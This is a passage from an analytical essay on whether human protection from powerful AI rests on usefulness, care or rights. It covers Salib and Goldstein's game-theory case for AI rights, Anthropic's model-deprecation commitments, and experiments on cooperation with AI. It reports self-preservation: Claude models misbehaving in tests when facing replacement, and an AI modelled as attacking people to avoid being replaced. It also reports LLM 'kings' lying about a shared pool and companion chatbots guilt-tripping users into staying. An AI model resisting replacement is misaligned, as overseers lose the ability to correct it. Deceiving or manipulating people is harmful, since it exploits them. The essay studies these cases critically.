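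Drago and Laine compare this future with states that depend on oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

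The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. A comparison of two countries cannot establish this, particularly as Oman also started with lower mortality. But Oman does show that a ruler can look after people whose taxes he does not need. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, lists Oman among the oil states where most people live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality figures.

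Norway is a better-known exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly strong democracies did not. They hope that good institutions could also protect people from the effects of AI. They are less hopeful that fear of revolt would protect people, because a ruler can withdraw welfare once the danger has passed, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make an uprising almost impossible.

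Rulers who live off oil revenue still need soldiers, police and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need restrains even governments that don't need taxpayers, because the people who enforce orders can refuse them. A government that automated its security forces would no longer face that restraint. This could happen without anyone planning it. Each government may automate to keep up with its rivals, and each company to keep up with its competitors, until people have little influence over either.

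Pensioners are a possible counterexample. They pay relatively little tax and seldom fight in wars, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes matter only while officials and soldiers are willing to enforce the result. This worry is reasonable for a fully automated state, but it depends on voters allowing such a state to develop while their votes still matter.

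Restrepo suggests that governments could give everyone an income from the profits of AI, or treat computing power as a public resource and share its returns. This would make up for low wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income when the state no longer needed their taxes. They also describe how AI companies could legally price some people out of food or heating. If the companies could make more money from land and energy than households could, they would bid up the price until some households could no longer afford these necessities.

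### What AI still needs from people

AI was still far from this kind of independence in late 2026. People made the chips it ran on, built and repaired its data centres, and maintained the power grid. An AI that got rid of everyone would have nobody to replace a burnt-out transformer. Computing power was also scarce. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain, so the computers equalled at most 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and counting operations is a poor measure of useful work, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much computing it would take to replace everyone.

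AI's effects on jobs had been uneven, and mass unemployment had not arrived. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others in which people starting out in occupations exposed to AI fared about 16% worse, while experienced workers in them were largely unaffected. This pattern could also have other causes, since companies that want to save money often start by hiring fewer beginners.

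If AI did cause it, the change fits a prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that employers will stop investing in people before machines can fully replace them. A company has less reason to train a junior programmer for ten years if it expects software to do the job in five. As in the restraint condition, protection depends on how long the stronger party expects to need the weaker one, so people may lose some of it while they are still useful.

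The need for human labour also protects some people much more than others. AI companies need chip engineers and electricians, but they don't need a retired teacher in the same way. For now the protection extends to some people the companies don't need directly, because engineers need food, hospitals and schools for their children, and would probably object if a company harmed their parents. An AI that wanted to escape human control still might not need everyone's goodwill. Bengio and colleagues note that, until robots could do the physical work, it could pay people to do it, or try to influence their leaders.

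### An AI that cares as a mother does

Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, does not think people can rely on being useful or in control. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even when it was much more intelligent than they were. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Entrepreneur. His reason for the proposal, according to Fortune (2025), was that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

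A mother who loves her baby does not feed it because it will be useful to her, so Hinton's proposal would protect people whom a self-interested AI had no reason to keep alive. It would also give them the kind of care that Stocker's hospital patient wanted from Smith. But Hinton admitted he did not know how to build such an AI. Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear how current training could make an AI benevolent, and Yudkowsky denies that a superintelligence would automatically come to love people as a parent does.

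Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested a small version of the idea in a simulated world where people get thirsty and an AI can either bring them water or carry on with its own task for a reward. Balogh proves that if the AI's training depends only on its own reward, and harm to others affects neither that reward nor what the AI observes, it will learn the same behaviour whatever counts as harm, so any concern for others has to come from something else.

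Balogh therefore gave the AI a fixed definition of harm, trained it to judge which actions were acceptable, and blocked any it judged unacceptable. In 486 trials the AI caused no avoidable harm, even when its task became more rewarding. Merely reducing the reward for harmful actions did not always prevent them, because a large enough reward could outweigh the reduction. Care that rests on self-interest can likewise fail when the strong have enough to gain from causing harm.

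The AI in the experiment is far from a superintelligence. Balogh's main guarantees cover a world with only 27 kinds of situation, all specified in advance, and assume nothing tampers with the veto. Hinton expects that a caring AI could switch off its care but would not want to. Balogh has no general result showing whether the AI in the experiment would choose to keep it.

Real parents are also a less reassuring model than Hinton suggests. Most care deeply about their children, but Indonesian parents seem to have educated their daughters less once a pension made the parents less dependent on them. Hinton has said that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). That is a serious drawback if the mother is a bad one. A neglected child may have relatives or a court to turn to, but people might have nobody strong enough to remove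 a superintelligence that treated them badly.

Even a devoted AI mother could harm us by doing too much. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) takes up the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI might spoil us. Rousse argues that caring for things and people takes skills that need practice, such as working out what matters to us, making commitments without knowing how they will turn out, and keeping promises. An AI that made our choices and managed our relationships could leave us comfortable but less able to care about anything.

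Rousse offers no measurements of this decline, and people might use the time AI saved them to look after one another. A good parent tries to prevent such a decline by letting a child make mistakes and gradually do without help. Hinton's comparison leaves it unclear how people would grow up, since the AI acting as their mother would always be far more capable than they were.

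## The self-interested case for giving AI systems rights

In 2026 AI companies could still delete, copy or retrain their models as they liked, so people were the stronger party. That may change, and some writers argue that people should give AI systems legal rights before it does, for the sake of human safety. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, set out this argument as a series of game-theory models. The argument requires only that an AI pursues goals and responds to incentives, whether or not it can feel anything.

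Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, focus mainly on moderately powerful AI. Such a system is roughly as capable as people, so it might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a fight. They thought the systems of early 2026 were still too weak to fit this description.

Under current law, AI systems are property. Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40%, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company gains by replacing the old AI, which has a reason to resist because it cannot pursue its goals once it is gone. Police and governments would probably take the company's side, so the AI has a reason to permanently disable people in general. The company's decision to replace it therefore puts everyone at risk.

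Salib and Goldstein give each side two choices, to attack or to leave the other alone. An attack by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

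The result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If an AI could expect only 2,500 from attacking peaceful people, it would leave them alone as long as it thought they would do the same. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### A right not to be harmed

Even if people promised never to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, its owner could still make it work almost entirely for the owner's benefit. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a fight, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000.

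This peace is fragile. The 1,500 and 3,500 add up to the 5,000 that people would gain from a successful attack. If an attack gained them only 3,999, the AI would still need 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving people with 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, but an AI that expected this would attack them. Even in the original example, people would be in danger if they stopped exploiting the AI, because it could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful.

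The promise is also hard to believe. Protecting the AI leaves people worse off, so they would gain by withdrawing the protection. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, the commitment problem also gives them a reason to attack first.

### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because a breach might leave no court, or nobody to bring the case. But courts could enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked.

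Suppose two sides each end up with 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither side risks going first. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

The AI needs the right to own property, or its owner could take what it earned. It also needs the right to sue over deliberate harm, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

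Trade makes both sides richer, so people as a whole would lose nothing by honouring these contracts. But the company that owns the AI might lose a lot, because it now keeps everything the AI produces and would have to let the AI sell its work to others. A self-interested company is unlikely to volunteer for that, so it would take a law to grant these rights, and the companies would have a reason to oppose it.

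Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they are only a loose guide to AI because they come from people, who all need food and cannot copy themselves overnight.

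### How patient both sides must be

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can be worth more than a successful attack because it can be repeated, whereas an attack ends the game. A successful attack brings 5,000 and a single trade brings each side only 3, but after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001.

This calculation leaves out discounting. A footnote suggests that including it would in general just mean that more rounds were needed, but that is true only of very patient parties. With a discount factor of δ per round, trading forever is worth

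3/(1 − δ)

This is at least 5,000 only if 1 − δ is at most 3/5,000, so δ must be at least 0.9994. If δ is lower, no number of rounds is enough.

| Discount factor per round | Value of trading forever | Rounds before trade is worth 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never |
| 0.99 | 300 | Never |

This requirement is easier to meet the more often the two sides trade. If they trade once a year, even a perfectly patient party must put the chance of the relationship ending at no more than 0.06% a year. If they trade every day, a discount factor of 0.9994 a day is equivalent to about 0.80 a year. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements, so frequent trade is a fair assumption.

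However, the AI may not expect to last long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, about 670 days later, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. At one trade a day, an AI with that lifespan would earn about 2,010, far less than the 5,000 from an attack. An AI with property might be able to buy the computing power to keep running, but only if its owner were required to let it.

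### A known last round

Trade can also break down if both sides know which round will be the last. In that round, trade would add 3 to what each side has and a successful attack would add 5,000, so both attack. Since both expect this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Salib and Goldstein accept in another footnote that cooperation in their main model requires a future with no fixed end.

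Their appendix nevertheless describes a game with exactly three rounds in which both players keep cooperating. Each round of cooperation gives both players 4. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent ends with 10 in total, and if both attack, each gets 2. After two rounds of cooperation, each player has 8. Cooperating again would bring each to 12, while attacking would leave the attacker with 10, so neither attacks.

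This works because the 10 is the attacker's total for the whole game and replaces the 8 it had already earned. If the attacker kept the 8, it would finish with 18, and cooperation would unravel in the usual way. It is hard to see why an attacker should lose its past gains. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI's only goal is to discover prime numbers. A war might wreck its computers, but the primes it had already found would still count towards its goal.

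Cooperation isn't certain even when trade is worth more than attacking, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein say a standard test of risk favours cooperation in the three-round game. But a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or cooperate expects 6 either way (half of 12 from cooperating, or the average of 10 and 2 from attacking). In the main model, a player who is just as unsure would cooperate only if trade were worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 rounds even without discounting.

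Salib and Goldstein suggest reducing this doubt by granting rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to demand them. People would be giving up profits they could easily have kept, so the systems would have some reason to believe that people meant to cooperate.

### AI systems strong enough to win

Salib and Goldstein concede that if an AI could defeat people with almost no risk or loss to itself, people would die whether or not they had given it rights.

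Giving AIs rights also stops protecting people once people have nothing the AIs want. Comparative advantage might delay this for a long time, they argue, but not if the AI is short of something people need to live. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't use up chips, but one short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

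A moderately powerful AI might also use its earnings to become strong enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make its rights conditional on not increasing its ability to harm people. They think that rights to improve itself, copy itself or keep its activities private would probably make people less safe. They also suggest that people should ensure that an AI would lose a lot by attacking, perhaps with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over.

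They conclude that rights would still reduce the danger overall, because without them a conflict is practically certain. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would have a 30% chance of losing a war with an AI now, but would certainly lose to one that had used its rights to grow stronger, and that rights cut the chance of war to 5%. Rights would then reduce the chance of defeat from 30% to 5% if war were otherwise certain, but raise it from 3% to 5% if the chance of war without them were only 10%.

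### Courts and the off switch

Like Hobbes's covenants, an AI's contracts would need a power to enforce them, and a court could do that only while the state was stronger than the AI. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law can at least change what people do. Judges are unlikely to enforce an AI's contract, and companies to give an outdated model a bank account, until the law requires it. Each side can also learn from the law what the other intends, even when the law can't force either of them to comply. This is a good answer for the human side of the bargain, but whether the AI keeps its side still depends on whether courts can take away something it values.

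Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who compared AI to an invasive species, fears that giving AI systems rights would take away people's main protection. Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* quotes him warning that rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". He compared granting them rights to giving hostile aliens citizenship. In a 2025 article in *Science*, he and Eric Elmoznino wrote that nuclear disarmament is difficult enough without anyone claiming that the bombs have a right to survive.

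*On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, replies that refusing a misaligned AI any right to preserve itself could make it less willing to cooperate. Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute similarly argues that people cannot safely live alongside digital minds through "coercion and control", according to Tech Digest's *AI showing signs of self-preservation* (2025). But the post accepts that a right to survive could interfere with safety, and agrees with Bengio that for now it would be better to build AI systems that are more like tools.

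Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to sue over deliberate harm, which they say largely overlaps with a right not to be harmed. They don't propose a right never to be switched off, and they favour investing in ways to shut down a dangerous AI. A law could reconcile the two by letting people switch off an AI in an emergency and pay compensation later if they were wrong.

They also expect people to override the rights if AI systems do something frightening enough. This partly answers Bengio, but it makes the rights less reassuring to an AI, which could lose them because of what another AI did.

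### Who pays for the harm

Pope Leo XIV has warned that giving AI rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. He told AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that "machines are tools, not persons" and that they feel neither joy nor pain.

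Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings, since companies have none and can still own property and sue. A more serious objection is that companies could use AI systems to escape responsibility. If an AI that owns $10,000 does $1 million of damage and only the AI is liable, the victim recovers 1% of the loss. A company could then avoid paying for accidents by leaving its riskiest work to AI systems with very little money.

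Salib and Goldstein argue that rules aimed only at people will fail once AI systems act without human oversight, and that an AI with property at least has something to lose by breaking the law. They also say they would welcome laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI. Their proposal is therefore compatible with making companies pay, but lawmakers would have to require this, because companies would prefer that only the AI be liable.

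### AI systems with nothing to sell

Economic rights are most useful to AI systems that can do valuable work and negotiate well. An AI that could suffer but had nothing to offer would be in much the same position as Hume's feeble creatures. Salib and Goldstein recognise that contract rights can harm those who use them badly, which is why the law usually lets children cancel their contracts. They cite a case in which a customer talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They would grant rights as soon as an AI could benefit from using them, so the least capable systems would have to wait.

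They reply that people have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, as factory farming shows. It is also very uncertain which AI systems, if any, could suffer, and what would be good for them. An AI with money and choices could pursue whatever was good for it without philosophers first having to settle what that is.

This is a good reason to give capable AI systems economic rights in addition to protection from cruelty, but not instead of it. Factory farming is also an awkward example for an argument from self-interest, because farmers depend on their animals for a living and many still find it profitable to treat them badly.

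### What companies have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has them can run it again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

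Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The third reason was safety, because in tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The fourth, which the company called the most speculative, was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

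Claude Opus 3 said in its interview that it was interested in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic later gave it a newsletter and planned to publish an essay a week for at least three months. The company also kept the model available to paying customers after its retirement. Anthropic said it wanted trusting relationships with its models for "both precautionary and prudential reasons". An earlier measure was mainly about welfare. In August 2025 the company let Claude Opus 4 end distressing conversations, and The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate* reports that it did so to protect the AI's welfare.

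These promises are much weaker than the rights Salib and Goldstein propose. A model cannot sue if Anthropic breaks them, and they last only as long as the company does. Preserving the weights might reassure an AI that wants to go on existing, but it would do little for one that wants to find prime numbers, because a model can't do that while in storage. Anthropic did not report in either announcement whether models that know about the promise resist replacement less. But storing weights is cheap, so Anthropic has little reason to stop.

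The safety and welfare reasons both favour keeping the weights, so this promise is weak evidence of which matters more to the company. Anthropic says that part of the solution is to train models to see replacement more positively. If that training made models entirely content to be replaced, the safety reason for keeping old weights would disappear, but the welfare reason might remain. The training could itself be a welfare problem, since it would be wrong to alter a person's wishes so that he no longer minded what you did to him.

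In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) argue that the tension is moderately strong. Safety researchers may confine, deceive, monitor, alter and shut down AI systems, and doing any of this to a person or an animal would raise serious moral questions. They recommend looking for measures that help with both safety and welfare, and working out in advance how to handle the remaining conflicts.

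Keeping the weights seems to be a measure of this kind, and Anthropic described it as a small, low-cost first step. Keeping every old model running would be a harder test of the company's motives, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 running but has not promised to keep the others running.

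## Observed behaviour between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein's proposed bargain with AI systems works only if people keep their side of it. Several teams have tested how people treat a cooperative AI by having participants play games for money with a partner they know is an AI.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments with people in the United States. In the first, a version of the trust game, the first player could settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who could then give each of them 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players, 75% shared when the first player was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI.

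People might cheat machines because they expect machines to cheat them. To check this, the researchers also asked players what they thought their partner would do:

| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
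| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People exploited the AI only in games where they gained by doing so. In the stag hunt, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100 but still finishes ahead of the partner. People treated the AI about as well as they treated each other in that game, so a wish to beat the machine does not explain why they treated it worse in other games. Distrust does not explain it either, because players expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person.

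In the ninth experiment, players could repay a partner who had already taken a risk to benefit them. Among players with a human partner, 43% did so, compared with 22% of those with an AI partner. Players also felt much less guilty about exploiting an AI than a person.

It is hard to blame the players for exploiting the AI, since it could not spend its points and nobody lost money. In a repeat of the trust game, Karpus and colleagues told half the players that the AI was earning money for an institution. The players still exploited it, but any loss would have fallen on an institution rather than a specific person.

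### Guilt and expectation

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% of second players shared with a person and 56% with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The Japanese players treated the AI better than the Americans did, even though they were, if anything, less confident that it would cooperate.

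On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had cheated a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and American players at 0.7. Americans who had cheated a person averaged 1.5. This fits the idea that guilt protects a partner who can't retaliate. But players rated their guilt only after the game, so the ratings can't show that guilt kept anyone from cheating. The Japanese sample was also too small to rule out a modest tendency to exploit machines, and the data date from the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot.

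In real life, an AI system often acts on a person's behalf. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, therefore had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who kept the winnings. Among 2,905 people, the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 56% when the other player made their own decisions and 49% when ChatGPT decided for them. The share willing to trust the other player fell from 74% to 62%, and offers in the ultimatum game were about 6% lower.

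Expectations did play a part in Dvorak's experiment. Players thought ChatGPT less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when it was deciding. Karpus's players had read that their AI was being developed to respond to outcomes much as people do, which may be why they trusted it more than Dvorak's players trusted ChatGPT. The losers in Dvorak's experiment were people, and some of them had not chosen to hand over the decision, which a computer had delegated at random. When players did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved as well as they did towards people.

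### Machines that always cooperate

If people exploit machines because they can, a machine that sometimes refuses to cooperate might do better. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,152 Chinese students in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before playing. Some partners were people and others were versions of GPT-4 with different instructions. The "cooperative" version was told to help its partner, the "selfish" version to look after itself, and the "fair" version to balance both sides' interests while slightly favouring its own.

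Students cooperated with the fair version about as often as they did with people, although it occasionally broke its promises. They cooperated less with the cooperative version, which always kept its promises. They rated that version more trustworthy and likeable than people, so their cheating did not come from a low opinion of it.

Fear of retaliation is an unlikely explanation, since nobody expected to meet the same partner twice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair version seemed more human because people also cooperate conditionally. This is plausible, but the instructions changed what the machine wrote as well as what it did, and the link between occasional broken promises and better treatment is only a correlation.

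Steady kindness can win more cooperation when people keep the same partner. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), people played repeatedly with a computer program that some of them believed was a person. Their odds of cooperating were about 2.3 times as high with a partner that always cooperated as with one that chose at random, and about 2.5 times as high with one that copied the player's last move. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found similar patterns of cooperation whether the partner was labelled "AI" or "human". Players expected cooperation and cheated anyway in only 10% to 20% of choices.

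People often exploit a machine more than a person, particularly in single encounters in the United States, but not everywhere or in every game. In a single encounter, self-interest is a reason to cheat a stranger, whether human or machine. Something other than self-interest therefore protects the human, and many people don't extend it to a machine. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that if rules oblige AI systems to cooperate with every user, exploiting them may become normal and the mutual benefit may disappear.

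### Language models with the upper hand

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one AI system power over others. Four copies of a language model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, a copy could take up to $30, and it earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of whatever everyone left. If less than $12 was left, the pool was gone for good. Otherwise, the remainder doubled, up to $120.

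In the equal version, all four choose at the same time. In another, a "boss" chooses after seeing what three "workers" have taken. In a third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything the "peasants" have left. In the final version, the king tells the peasants the size of the pool and can lie about it.

Suppose each peasant takes $15, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20, and the remaining $60 grows back to $120. Repeating this for 12 rounds earns it $240. If it takes all $75 in the first round, it earns $25 and the game ends. A selfish king should therefore take $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth, for a total of $245.

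Most did not. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

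As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what the peasants left and ruined the pool almost at once. Kings that could misstate the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly understating it so that the peasants would take less.

When Borah gave the models a separate quiz, all six chose a sustainable plan over an immediate grab in at least 92% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini also picked a sustainable amount to take every time. The models seem able to foresee the harm when asked, as the argument for care requires, but they did not act on that foresight when playing.

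Borah also had two people read 360 samples of the models' written reasoning and judge whether each showed concern for the group or for the model's own payoff. GPT-4o's reasoning as king showed concern for the group 90% of the time, and 50% when it could lie. GPT-5's reasoning did so 80% of the time as boss, 25% as king and never as a king who could lie. The models' reasoning did not always match their behaviour. Llama sometimes wrote about balancing extraction with conservation but still took $60.

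In the run that Borah plots, the GPT-4o king took very little for most of the game, then a large share in the last round, when sparing the pool could no longer benefit it. Its stated reasons were about everyone's future welfare, but a patient and entirely selfish king would have spared the pool for just as long, so even GPT-4o's restraint is less reassuring than it looks.

The experiment can't show whether the models took more because their victims could not retaliate. Peasants had the same powers as workers, including the power to take more in the next round, but the limit on how much the leader could take was different. Comparing the same model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games would better isolate the effect of retaliation. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts for both games. In the ultimatum prompt, the model is a proposer who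 must divide $100 with another player and reply with a single whole number. Such tests are artificial because no money changes hands and a low offer harms no one.

Borah's results are a poor guide to how an AI would treat people at work, because the victims were copies of the model, the models had no way to negotiate, and AI companies had released stronger models by late 2026. The words "king" and "peasant" probably did not cause the behaviour, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost identically when Borah replaced those words with neutral labels. The comparison with people is less reliable. Borah finds GPT-4o closest to the human kings of an earlier experiment, but the human figures are impossible, because they show kings taking an average of $18.16 when peasants left them an average of $13.41.

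### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, a partner or a source of emotional support. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extras, so the companies that own them depend on users staying. The users depend on the companies too. When one app, Replika, removed its erotic roleplay, some users described something like grief.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

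The manipulative share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish, a wellness app. The reported average of 37% excludes Flourish.

Experiments then tested the replies on people. In one, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, and could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 adults only read an exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

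| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to give up the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
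| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hook kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to argue. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, and one offered to chat after eight that evening with the chatbot that had "grabbed" them.

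A company that thinks ahead has a selfish reason to stop its chatbots from begging users to stay, since begging may drive them away for good. It has no such reason to remove the hook that tempts users to keep talking, which kept people longest and made them no more likely to say they would quit. Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently didn't mind it. However, they were only imagining an app when they gave these ratings, and real users may find the hook annoying after a month.

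### Keeping users and doing them good

For much of a conversation, what keeps a user engaged may also be good for her. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that AI companions reduce loneliness, and a lonely person who feels better will probably come back. The two goals conflict when the user wants to go to bed. Someone who cared about her would let her go, while someone who only needed her company would try to keep her talking. The argument from self-interest gives a company that depends on users' attention a reason to keep her talking, because it loses her time when she leaves, and her sleep matters to it only if a tired user eventually cancels.

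Flourish suggests a company can act differently. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the study. But one app is weak evidence about incentives, and Chai had a much lower rate of manipulative replies than Replika even though it carried advertising.

The companies have a fair defence. De Freitas and colleagues did not establish that anyone designed these replies, which might instead have come from training a model to sound like a person, since people also protest when their friends leave early. Several of the apps let users create their own characters, and a user who chooses a possessive one may be getting what they wanted. Participants in the experiment could also end the conversation with a prominent button. But a company that didn't intend the begging can still test for it and remove it, and whether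 it does may depend on how much it earns from the begging.

De Freitas and colleagues think such replies may count as "dark patterns", the US Federal Trade Commission's term for designs that impair people's choices, and may fall under the European Union's rules on manipulative AI. Official action since then has mainly concerned children and people in crisis. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including the owner of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement and protect young users. A mother had already sued Character.ai over her son's suicide, and a federal judge had let the case go ahead that May. In October Character.ai announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

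California passed a law on companion chatbots the same month. Among other things, chatbots must, at least every three hours, remind users known to be children to take a break. A company paid for each minute of use would have little reason to do this voluntarily.
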